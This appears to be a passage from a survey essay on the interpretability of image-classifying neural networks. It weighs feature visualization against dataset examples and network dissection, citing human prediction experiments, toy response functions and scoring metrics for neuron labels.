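In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue that maximizing a hidden unit's response encourages repeated patterns and strange colors. Instead, they collect the image patches that excite the unit most and look for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the patches. To compare two distributions, they sort the activations in each and match them by rank. For example, the activations 1, 4, 2 and 5, 0, 3 become 1, 2, 4 and 0, 3, 5, and each matched pair differs by one.

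A matching distribution can still include background, since a unit that detects birds' beaks might respond best to photographs that also contain grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's response. The resulting pictures look much more like ordinary objects, but they no longer show the input that excites the unit most. They also depend on the reference patches, so a different probe dataset could change them.

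Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can replace the older generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a fixed diffusion model generate an image that strongly activates the chosen units. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), going through a prompt loses information, especially for units inside the network. The paper proposes EnergyDPS, a diffusion method that avoids prompts, and warns that hand-designed penalties can introduce their own biases.

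*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies features inside a diffusion model. It starts from a picture made while a feature was artificially strengthened, then changes the model's compressed version of that picture to excite the feature as much as possible. Starting there probably helps the search find something recognizable, but a person should check whether a detail in the final picture was already in the first one.

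### Noise or the prior's own picture

An image prior is anything that makes some images easier for the search to reach than others, such as a penalty, a fixed set of magnitudes or a generator. Without a prior, the search tends to find noise that tells us little about how the unit responds to photographs. Adding one can help, but part of the image may then come from the prior, and we can't tell which part by looking at the image.

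The two-input unit makes this concrete. Suppose we maximize

$$0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu x_2^2$$

where a larger $\mu$ makes the unnatural second axis more costly. The optimum is $(0.6,\ 0.8/\mu)$. With $\mu = 1$, it is the familiar $(0.6, 0.8)$, and with $\mu = 100$, it is $(0.6, 0.008)$. The second answer is a better guide to the unit's responses to natural inputs, but it almost completely hides the input to which the unit is most sensitive.

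Fel and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a vision transformer. They removed the random changes from MACO and from the method of Olah and colleagues, then measured the class unit's response and how far the pictures were from real images of the class:

| Search | Response | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with random crops and noise | 5.1 | 618 |
| MACO with noise only | 8.2 | 680 |
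| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 707 |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 3.2 | 673 |
| The same without random changes | 12.4 | 736 |

In both methods, dropping the random changes at least doubled the response and made the pictures less realistic. A readable feature visualization therefore usually shows the input that excites the unit most within the method's constraints, and the unit may respond much more to an unreadable picture.

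Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their pictures reflected the generator's biases. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. They altered the images by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first network, swapping the color channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. They then used the same generator, trained on normal photographs, to make pictures that strongly activated the output units. The units for ordinary classes mostly gave normal-looking pictures, while those for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colors or blurred details, depending on the network.

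This is good evidence that the generator doesn't force every unit's image to show whole objects in natural colors. The test is less informative about hidden units, because nobody knows what their images should look like. It also used large, consistent changes to the training images, so it doesn't show that the generator would reproduce a subtle preference or a preference for something it draws badly.

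### Whether several pictures can separate unit from prior

One reply to the dilemma is to make many pictures of the same unit. Olah and colleagues do this by adding a diversity term to the objective, which rewards a set of images for differing from each other:

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G_a, G_b)$$

For each image $a$, the Gram matrix $G_a$ records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same locations. The cosine between two images' matrices is higher when the matrices are similar, so the search has to vary the texture while keeping the unit's response high. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, likewise search for a batch of images that all excite the unit but are as distinct as possible, to find out which changes to an image leave the response unaffected.

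Generating a diverse set of images that excite a unit helps show which details the unit doesn't need. If eyes appear in one image but not in another that excites the unit just as strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes. Diversity is less useful for identifying what came from the prior, because the whole set usually comes from a search with a single prior. If a generator can't draw faces, none of its images will show one. Olah and colleagues report that the diversity term, which rewards differences between the images, can also produce unrelated artifacts such as eyes.

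The second part of the reply is to repeat the search with several priors and trust what the pictures share. This works if the priors have different biases. A striped texture that appears with a penalty on fine detail, with MACO and with a generator probably reflects the unit. But priors can share a bias, and many are derived from the same kinds of photographs. For the two-input unit, every prior that strongly penalizes $x_2$ gives an optimum close to $(0.6, 0)$. Anyone who trusted that agreement would wrongly conclude that the unit ignores $x_2$.

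We can learn more by varying the strength of the prior. If a feature disappears as the prior gets stronger, either the unit is sensitive to something that photographs rarely contain, or the search found noise. If a feature appears only with strong priors, the prior may have supplied it. We can also keep the prior fixed and change the unit, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Details that appear for many unrelated units are more likely to come from the prior.

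Together, these comparisons can show that a detail depends on the unit or on the prior. They can't eliminate the prior's influence, because every legible picture comes from a search that favors some images over others. So a feature visualization should come with a description of its prior, just as a network dissection label should come with the name of its probe dataset.

### Two units with the same peak

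Even a perfect search with no prior would find only the top of the unit's response curve. Let $s$ measure how closely an image resembles a certain preferred input, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for the preferred input itself. Suppose unit A's response is $s$ and unit B's is $s^8$:

| Resemblance $s$ | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00002 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
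| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Units A and B have the same preferred input and the same maximum activation, so an ideal search would produce the same picture for both. But if that input is a lamp, unit A responds to anything that looks somewhat like one, while unit B hardly responds unless the resemblance is very close.

The difference is greatest if photographs never come near the peak. If their resemblance reaches only 0.5, unit A gets halfway to its maximum, while unit B barely responds. This is a realistic concern because feature visualizations usually produce much larger activations than natural images do, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). We might then call unit B a lamp detector because of its feature visualization, even though no photograph of a lamp excites it noticeably.

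Network dissection doesn't separate these units well either. Each unit has its own threshold, and both rank images in the same order, so their masks would be almost identical. To distinguish them, we need their actual responses to images across the whole range. Olah and colleagues count it as an advantage of dataset examples that they can include images that excite a unit weakly or moderately, as well as those that excite it most.

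The input that excites a unit most does not show what lowers the unit's response. To find that, one can search for the input with the most negative response, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows a unit whose highest response is to wheels and whose most negative response is to something that seems to have eyes. A unit's response can also have several peaks, and a single search finds at most one of them.

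### From a picture to a word

Activation maximization usually produces a picture, so a person still has to name what the unit detects. As Erhan and colleagues wrote in 2009, "it is up to us to decide which examples would 'fit' these features". The name does not have to come from a fixed list, as it does in network dissection, but the viewer has to think of it. According to *Learned Features*, many pictures show abstract features for which we have no words or concepts. For others, a viewer can say little more than that the image may need to contain some yellow.

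A clear picture can also suggest the wrong label for a unit. Olah and colleagues show one unit's picture, which has two eyes and downward-curving edges and looks like the top of a dog's head. When they added the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. They concluded that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The dataset photographs that excited the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur.

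Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence for what you already believe and explain away the rest. Someone who had settled on "dog head" could treat the eyes as proof and the spoon as a mistake by the unit. Fel and colleagues warn that repeated patterns and unimportant elements in a picture can encourage this bias. They fade out the regions that mattered least during the search, which may help viewers look in the right place, but viewers still have to decide what to call what they see.

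Bias can enter before anyone chooses a word for what the unit detects. If researchers keep adjusting the search until something familiar appears, the familiar result is partly their own choice. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the highest-quality images. They also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a clearer picture doesn't necessarily excite the unit more.

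Large claims can depend on how people read these pictures. Freiesleben describes Olah and colleagues' 2020 paper on circuits as perhaps the strongest defense of the view that individual units store concepts, and says they reached this view by examining many units with activation maximization. He also cites Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that work on concepts in networks relies too much on intuition and too little on testable hypotheses.

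A proposed label becomes testable if the person who chose it predicts the unit's responses to new photographs before those responses are measured. The photographs should include things that resemble the picture but don't fit the label. A unit that detects dog heads should respond weakly to a furry-looking spoon and strongly to a hairless dog, while a unit that detects fur texture should do the opposite. It also helps to have several people name the picture independently, without knowing which layer or network it came from. If one person sees a dog and another sees a rug, the picture alone isn't enough to choose a label.

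## Whether a preferred input predicts responses to ordinary images

If a feature visualization shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied it should be able to say which new photographs will excite the unit. The network's responses then decide whether the person is right, however convincing the picture looks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation along these lines:

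$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The second term accounts for the responses people can guess without help. If they would be right 60% of the time anyway, 67% accuracy is a gain of only 7 points.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first test of this kind on units inside a network. They used Inception V1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that strongly excited a unit on one side of the screen and reference images that gave its lowest responses on the other. These were either all photographs or all synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Two new photographs,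 one from each end of the unit's range, appeared in the middle, and participants had to choose the one that excited the unit more.

Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from each extreme, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine from each extreme, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
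| One strongly exciting image, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people who saw no reference images did little better. The synthetic pictures therefore carry information about how units respond to photographs. But ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, carried more information. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

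One might object that reference photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that we mostly want to explain responses to natural inputs, and that supporters of feature visualization consider it a strength that the method doesn't rely on natural images. Their reply seems right if the aim is to predict responses, but 92% accuracy doesn't show that participants knew what the units detect. If all nine reference photographs show dogs on grass, a person can choose the test image of a dog on grass without knowing whether the unit responds to dogs, fur or grass.

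The task also tests only which of two images a unit responds to more strongly, so it can't distinguish the two units with responses $s$ and $s^8$, which rank all images in the same order. Borowski and colleagues took their test photographs from the extremes of each unit's range because they wanted to measure the best possible performance.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization claim that a synthetic picture isolates what causes a unit to respond, while a photograph also contains things that merely tend to accompany the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by changing photographs. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the response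 most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads and not to grass should choose the copy in which the dog's head is visible.

The experiment again used Inception V1, with 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference image. The team also calculated how well simple rules would do without any reference images:

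| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the region with less variation | 63% |

The synthetic pictures raised accuracy by 7 points over no reference images and by 4 points over the best simple rules. Lack of effort by the online participants probably doesn't explain the small gain, because the two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

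This result counts more heavily against the causal claim than the earlier one. Photographs could be more useful in the first task because of overall resemblance, but here both copies show the same scene, so resemblance helps much less. If synthetic pictures were better at separating causes from the features that usually accompany them, the advantage should have appeared here. Showing photographs alongside the synthetic pictures didn't help either, although people who interpret units often look at both.

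However, a square of fixed size may cover an eye and the fur around it together, so the test can't show whether someone has learned that the eye matters and the fur doesn't. On some trials, the two copies excited the unit by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger, and it varied greatly from unit to unit. The average therefore combines some units that people could predict well with many for which they did little better than chance.

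Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much more often participants made the same choices than expected by chance. People who saw synthetic pictures made relatively inconsistent choices. The team suggests that different people use the same information in photographs because photographs are more familiar.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might have units that are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with 6.8 million for Inception V1, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

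With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The team made no synthetic pictures for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. Synthetic pictures from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input were much more helpful than those from the ordinary version of the same network, but photographs were still far better.

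The team then made the task harder for two of the networks by changing only the test photographs. They used photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of a unit's responses instead of the strongest and weakest examples in the whole dataset. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were synthetic pictures, and fell sharply but less far when they were photographs.

A photograph at the 99th percentile excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do, but in a collection of a million, ten thousand would excite it even more. The reference images come from the very top of the range, and what people learned from them seems to apply mainly to photographs that are also near the top. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate cluster of responses with a different cause, which would make the task unfair. They found that the distribution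 of responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. This makes separate clusters less likely, but a unit that responds to two unrelated things could also produce a smooth distribution.

This is probably the most important of the human results for judging a detector label. The label "dog detector" should help us predict a unit's responses to ordinary dog photographs, not just to the few that activate it most.

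### Later versions of the test

These experiments used networks and visualization methods from 2023 or earlier. Two later works applied the task to newer methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in an image. The study used three networks and 174 participants, with a control group who saw no visualizations. Both the kind of visualization and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so a poor result for one method doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

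Görgün and colleagues ran the task with 42 participants and nine hidden units of a ResNet-50. Participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL's pictures, 89% with MACO's and 87% with those of the older Fourier method. The exact percentages match 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL's lead over MACO may be only eight answers. The researchers reported no group that saw photographs or no pictures, so we can't tell how much the pictures helped or whether they beat the baseline that earlier pictures had failed to beat. VITAL also builds its pictures to match the patches that excite a unit most, so its pictures may share some of the advantages of photographs.

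Another result from the same work suggests that some pictures aren't preferred inputs. For 90 hidden units, Görgün and colleagues compared responses to the pictures with responses to the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. In randomly chosen pairs, the picture excited the unit more than the photograph did 31% of the time when it was made with the Fourier method, 26% with MACO, and 56% with VITAL. Feature visualizations often produce much larger responses than photographs, but evidently not with every network and every setting of the search.

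Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing how well people understand all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automated measures. They also tried two simple measures themselves, how concentrated a unit's activation map was and how rarely the unit fired, but neither usefully predicted how well people understood the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automated measures of how clear a unit's examples are and compares them with people's judgments. That comparison is necessary because *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021), which studied explanation methods more generally, found that automated measures did not reflect what helped people.

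Automated prediction tests are already common for language models. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it, and a prediction task then scores the description. OpenAI introduced a version in 2023 in which GPT-4 simulates the feature's activations. Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, made scoring about 150 times cheaper, partly by asking only which texts activate the feature. These tests also check whether an explanation predicts activations, but the explanation is a verbal description rather than a picture. A similar test of feature visualizations would measure how well another model can predict activations from a picture, which may differ from how well a person can.

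### Whether the network processes the picture like a photograph

A feature visualization could be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs because it activates the unit through a different path in the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in Inception V1. They chose units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class, and recorded the activations in every earlier layer for photographs and feature visualizations of the same classes.

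For each layer, they calculated the Spearman correlation between two images' activations, which is high if the same units tend to rank high for both. They then put the result on a scale set by ordinary photographs:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{picture}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ compares photographs of a class with its feature visualization, $s_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of the same class with each other, and $s_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5 in some layer, and a cat photograph and an airplane photograph have a correlation of 0.3. The similarity is then 0 if a cat photograph and the cat visualization have a correlation of 0.3, and 0.5 if their correlation is 0.4.

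| Part of the network | Similarity, averaged over classes |
|---|---|
| First two thirds of the layers | near 0 |
| Last third of the layers | rising toward the output |

For most of the network, the cat visualization resembled cat photographs about as little as a photograph of an airplane would. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture may have unusual colors or textures and still show the right object. The difference in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because Olah and colleagues describe the units there as responding to patterns and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with real cats.

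Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. For this method and network, that is reasonable as a conclusion about how the network computes its output from pixels. But the visualizations could still help people predict the output. A network probably processes a line drawing of a cat differently from a photograph in most early layers too, yet a viewer could use the drawing to choose the right photographs. The experiments with people show that visualizations can give some help of this kind, at least when the photographs activate the unit very strongly or very weakly.

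The scale may also be unreliable in the earliest layers. If a layer's responses to two cats are hardly more alike than its responses to a cat and an airplane, the denominator is close to zero, and a small change in the numerator changes the score a lot. Even a high similarity would not prove that a picture is trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues present the comparison as a check that a good method must pass, and liken it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't rule out every illness.

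They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behavior on ordinary images barely changes.

### When a preferred input guarantees a prediction

Geirhos and colleagues also consider a perfect search, in which a viewer knows exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest responses and what those responses are. They ask whether she could then predict the unit's response to a new input exactly, approximately, or at least well enough to say whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

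Two units, each with an input of only two pixels between 0 and 1, show the difficulty:

$$f = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad g = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

| Input | Response of $f$ | Response of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both units respond most to $(1, 1)$ and least to $(0, 0)$, so the viewer has identical information about them. But at $(1, 0)$, $f$ is close to its maximum and $g$ is close to its minimum, so whatever rule she uses, she will be wrong about at least one of them. She could always guess 0.5, halfway between the extremes, and never be off by more than 0.5. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, no rule could guarantee an error below 0.49 for both units.

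Both units are very simple. Each is affine, meaning that its response is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each is also monotonic, since raising a pixel never lowers the response, and convex, since the response to a blend of two inputs is never above the same blend of their responses. A small neural network could learn either one from suitable data. Knowing all this is still not enough to predict a unit's responses to ordinary images from its preferred input, and Geirhos and colleagues prove the same in general for each of these kinds of function.

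To be certain how a unit will respond to other images, a viewer needs to know much more than its preferred input. If she knows that the unit's response is constant, one value is enough to predict every response. If she knows that the response is an affine function of a single input, she needs its values at two different inputs. For example, such a unit that responds 0.2 at input 0 and 0.8 at input 1 must respond 0.5 at input 0.5.

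A limit on how fast a unit's response can change is sometimes enough to tell whether a response is closer to its minimum or its maximum. Suppose a unit has one input, with a minimum response of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$. If the response can change by at most 1.2 per unit of input, then at $x=0.4$ the response can't be higher than 0.48, so it must be closer to the minimum. If the limit is 2, the response could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, so it could be closer to either one. For neural networks, a small enough limit is rarely known.

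The theorems show only that another function with the same extremes could always exist. They don't show that training tends to produce one, or that predictions usually fail. They also cover every possible input, including the static that makes up nearly all of pixel space, whereas participants in the experiments judged only photographs. Viewers have to bring their own assumptions to the picture, and may reasonably assume, for example, that a unit which responds strongly to one striped image will respond to others. But accuracy fell sharply with less extreme photographs, which shows that such assumptions often help only a little.

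Measuring more responses can provide information that the extremes leave out. For the two-pixel units, the response to $(1, 0)$ is enough to tell $f$ from $g$. If the viewer knows that the unit is affine, this additional response also determines all the others. A real unit has far more inputs and isn't affine, so a short list of responses can't determine all the others, but a few photographs that produce moderate responses can rule out labels that fit the preferred input perfectly.

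### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can accept all this and reply that a picture is only meant to suggest a hypothesis, such as "this unit detects fur", which other evidence then tests. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures "for exploratory but not for confirmatory use cases", together with other methods such as photographs from the dataset.

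This defence is good but limited. A source of hypotheses doesn't have to be reliable if tests can reject the bad ones, and accuracies of 72% and 82% show that the pictures contain information. The averages also come from people who spent seconds on each trial. A researcher who studies one unit for weeks may learn more from its picture, although the researchers who took part in the experiments had little advantage over the other participants.

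The experiments undermine the claim that synthetic pictures are the best place to start. Photographs from the dataset are easier to obtain and were at least about as helpful in each experiment that compared the two. The pictures are worth the extra effort if they suggest hypotheses that photographs don't, for instance by leaving out the grass that always surrounds a lawn mower. The task with covered photographs tested for this kind of advantage and showed none on average. The advantage may still exist for particular units, but someone would have to show it for each one.

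The defence also depends on the quality of the tests that follow. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the pictures for one feature of an image generator clearly show a human figure at two of the three stages of generation where the feature is most active. At the third, they are plain and show no figure. The dataset examples also show human figures, in various artistic styles. This agreement supports the label, but both kinds of evidence come from inputs that activate the feature strongly. They can't show whether the feature also responds to statues or to coats on a stand, or whether it misses most of the people in ordinary pictures.

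A stricter test would be to predict a unit's responses to new photographs before measuring them, as with the furry-looking spoon and the hairless dog, especially if researchers also recorded how strong each response was. The evidence for curve detectors comes closest to this standard because it combines several independent tests. For most units, the only test of a feature visualization is a comparison with a few photographs that also activate the unit most strongly.

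## When two methods label the same unit differently

Network dissection and activation maximization can label the same unit differently without either being wrong. Suppose a probe dataset contains a million photographs. Cat faces appear in 100 of them (0.01%) and cars in 40,000 (4%), and no photograph contains both. A unit's response is about 10 to every cat face, about 6 to every car, and close to 0 to everything else. For simplicity, this example counts whole photographs instead of pixels.

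The top 0.5% of the unit's responses come from 5,000 photographs, which include all 100 cat faces and 4,900 of the cars:

| | Cat face | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Average response | 10 | 6 |
| Share of firings on the concept | 2% | 98% |
| Share of the concept covered | 100% | 12% |
| IoU | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Network dissection labels the unit a car detector, since "car" passes the 0.04 cut-off and "cat face" doesn't. Activation maximization searches for the image that produces the strongest response, so it will produce a cat's face if cat faces activate the unit most in synthetic images, as they do in photographs. Both answers are correct, but the first is what usually appears in a photograph when the unit fires strongly, and the second is what activates it most.

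Either label alone would lead to bad predictions. "Cat face" is wrong for 98% of the strong firings, while "car" doesn't predict the strongest ones. If we counted only the top 0.1% of responses as strong, network dissection would label the unit "cat face" instead, with an IoU of 0.10 compared with 0.02 for "car". The two labels have equal IoU at a threshold of about 0.2%.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

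The unit in this example is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case, unit 4e:55 of Inception V1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars, because its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing common to all three. That is a good reason to doubt that there is a shared property people can see, though it can't exclude one they would miss.

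"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" attributes units that respond to several unrelated things to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many units that also do other things. In one layer of Inception V1, a unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the car information goes to several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Suppose unit A responds 1 to poodles, unit B responds 1 to beagles, and both respond 0.7 to cars. A later unit that computes $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ can still detect cars, because it responds 0.4 to a car and 0 to either dog alone. But it responds 1 to a poodle and a beagle in the same picture, as if a car were there. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear together. A layer of $n$ units has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular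 directions grows exponentially with $n$, so superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has units.

If this is why a unit is polysemantic, the unit may be the wrong thing to label. In the example, the label "car" fits the combination $A + B - 1$, but not A or B alone. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such combinations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to split some polysemantic units into simpler features and to fill gaps among the network's curve detectors.

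It can be hard to say how many things a polysemantic unit detects. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) uses clustering to group similar items among the things that excite a unit. One unit responds most to peacocks and vans, and the method separates its responses into two groups. For another unit, the number of groups depends on the distance threshold, which sets how different two groups must be to count as separate. There are two groups at thresholds between about 16 and 28, but three at 15. Language models have polysemantic units too, and in *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that these units are hard to capture with methods that describe a unit in a single pass.

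### Scores that disagree about the same responses

A single method can also give a unit conflicting labels when it uses different scores. In the table for the cat-and-car unit, "cat face" scores better on average response and on the share of the concept covered, while "car" scores better on the other two measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 such scores, starting with an imaginary pet unit. The probe dataset has six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the first three.

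| Label | Share of firings on the concept | Share of the concept covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The share of firings on the concept is the same for "pet" as for the broader "animal", and the share of the concept covered is the same for "pet" as for the narrower "dog" and "cat". The original paper calls the first share "recall" and the second "precision", the reverse of how many other papers use these words.

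The paper turns the example into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept for a unit and removes half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the same number of labels as there were originally to random inputs, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. We can work out what happens for a unit that fires on 100 of 10,000 images, all of which show pets, if there are no other pets in the dataset:

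| Score | Correct labels | Half removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings on the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the concept covered | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy (share of images where unit and label agree) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Chance that a labeled image excites the unit more than an unlabeled one | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.75 |

Accuracy barely changes because most images have no pet label and don't make the unit fire. For a unit that fires on only 10 images, removing half the labels would lower its accuracy by 0.0005. A score passes only if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every version of the tests.

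Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC, which is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. The score behind CLIP-Dissect passed with some settings and failed with others. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when half of the sample came from a unit's strongest responses and half was random. Researchers who study language models often sample this way to save money.

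Real labels don't go wrong by losing half of their instances at random, but the extra-labels test gave almost the same results when it used broader categories instead of random extra labels. The paper also checked whether correct labels scored above incorrect ones for units with known concepts, mostly output units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 averaged 0.81, and the share of firings on the concept averaged 0.67. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the size of every response, whereas IoU records only whether each response exceeds a threshold.

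A score that passes both tests can still hide a conflict between labels. For the cat-and-car unit, the responses have a correlation of about 0.99 with "car" and about 0.08 with "cat face", so correlation, the most successful score, favors "car" even more strongly than IoU does. The correct description, "cat face or car", raises the IoU only from 0.122 for "car" alone to 0.125, because there are so few cat faces.

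### Several measures on the same real units

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared measures on thousands of hidden units in AlexNet, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit, fc6.1199, appears to be an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies if we look only at its strongest responses:

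| Measure | Result for "Monarch butterfly" |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 most exciting photographs that show Monarchs | 98% |
| Share of all Monarchs that are among those 60 | 5% |
| Monarchs to which the unit doesn't respond at all | 72 of 1,241 |
| Selectivity based on average responses | 0.92 |
| Share of photographs above the "best" threshold that show something else | about 99% |

The selectivity measure in the table compares the average response to the class, $\mu_A$, with the average response to all other photographs, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

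$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

This measure can be close to 1 even if the unit misses most of the class. Suppose a unit responds with equal strength to 10% of the pictures in a class and 0.5% of all other pictures, and does not respond to the rest. The formula gives $(0.1 - 0.005)/(0.1 + 0.005) \approx 0.90$, although the unit misses 90% of the class. In the layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues examined scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 photographs in one class.

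The figure of 99% in the last row of the table exaggerates the problem in the other direction. The "best" threshold maximizes the difference between the share of the class above it and the share of all other photographs above it. For the Monarch unit, this difference was 0.82, which a unit would also reach if 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other photographs exceeded the threshold. Since there are only 1,241 Monarchs, about 98% of the photographs above the threshold would then show something else. In a collection with equal numbers of Monarchs and other photographs, only about 8% would. The 99% figure therefore reflects the rarity of Monarchs in the collection at least as much as it reflects the unit.

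Gale and colleagues also showed people synthetic pictures of each unit's preferred inputs and asked whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. For 59% of output units, at least 80% of viewers said yes, compared with only 4% of units in conv5 and 3% in fc6. The researchers had told viewers to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a color, shape or texture, so the other units may still respond to something people can describe.

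Even for the few units whose pictures people could name, the name often conflicted with other measures. In conv5, these were only 4% of units, or about eleven, so percentages based on them are rough. The name matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most for 34% of them, and never matched the class with the highest selectivity score. For example, viewers named unit 183 "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its most selective class was "monitor". But all the measures agreed about one unit in fc6. Viewers saw green apples or peppers, and both the top photograph and the most selective class were Granny Smith apples.

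The study also examined the units with the highest network dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. An earlier criterion for an object detector required 75% of a unit's top 60 images to belong to the object's class. On ImageNet photographs, none of these units met it for buses. This counts against the label, but the comparison isn't quite fair because ImageNet gives each photograph only one class. A photograph of a bus behind a traffic light may be classed as a traffic light, whereas network dissection would have counted the bus.

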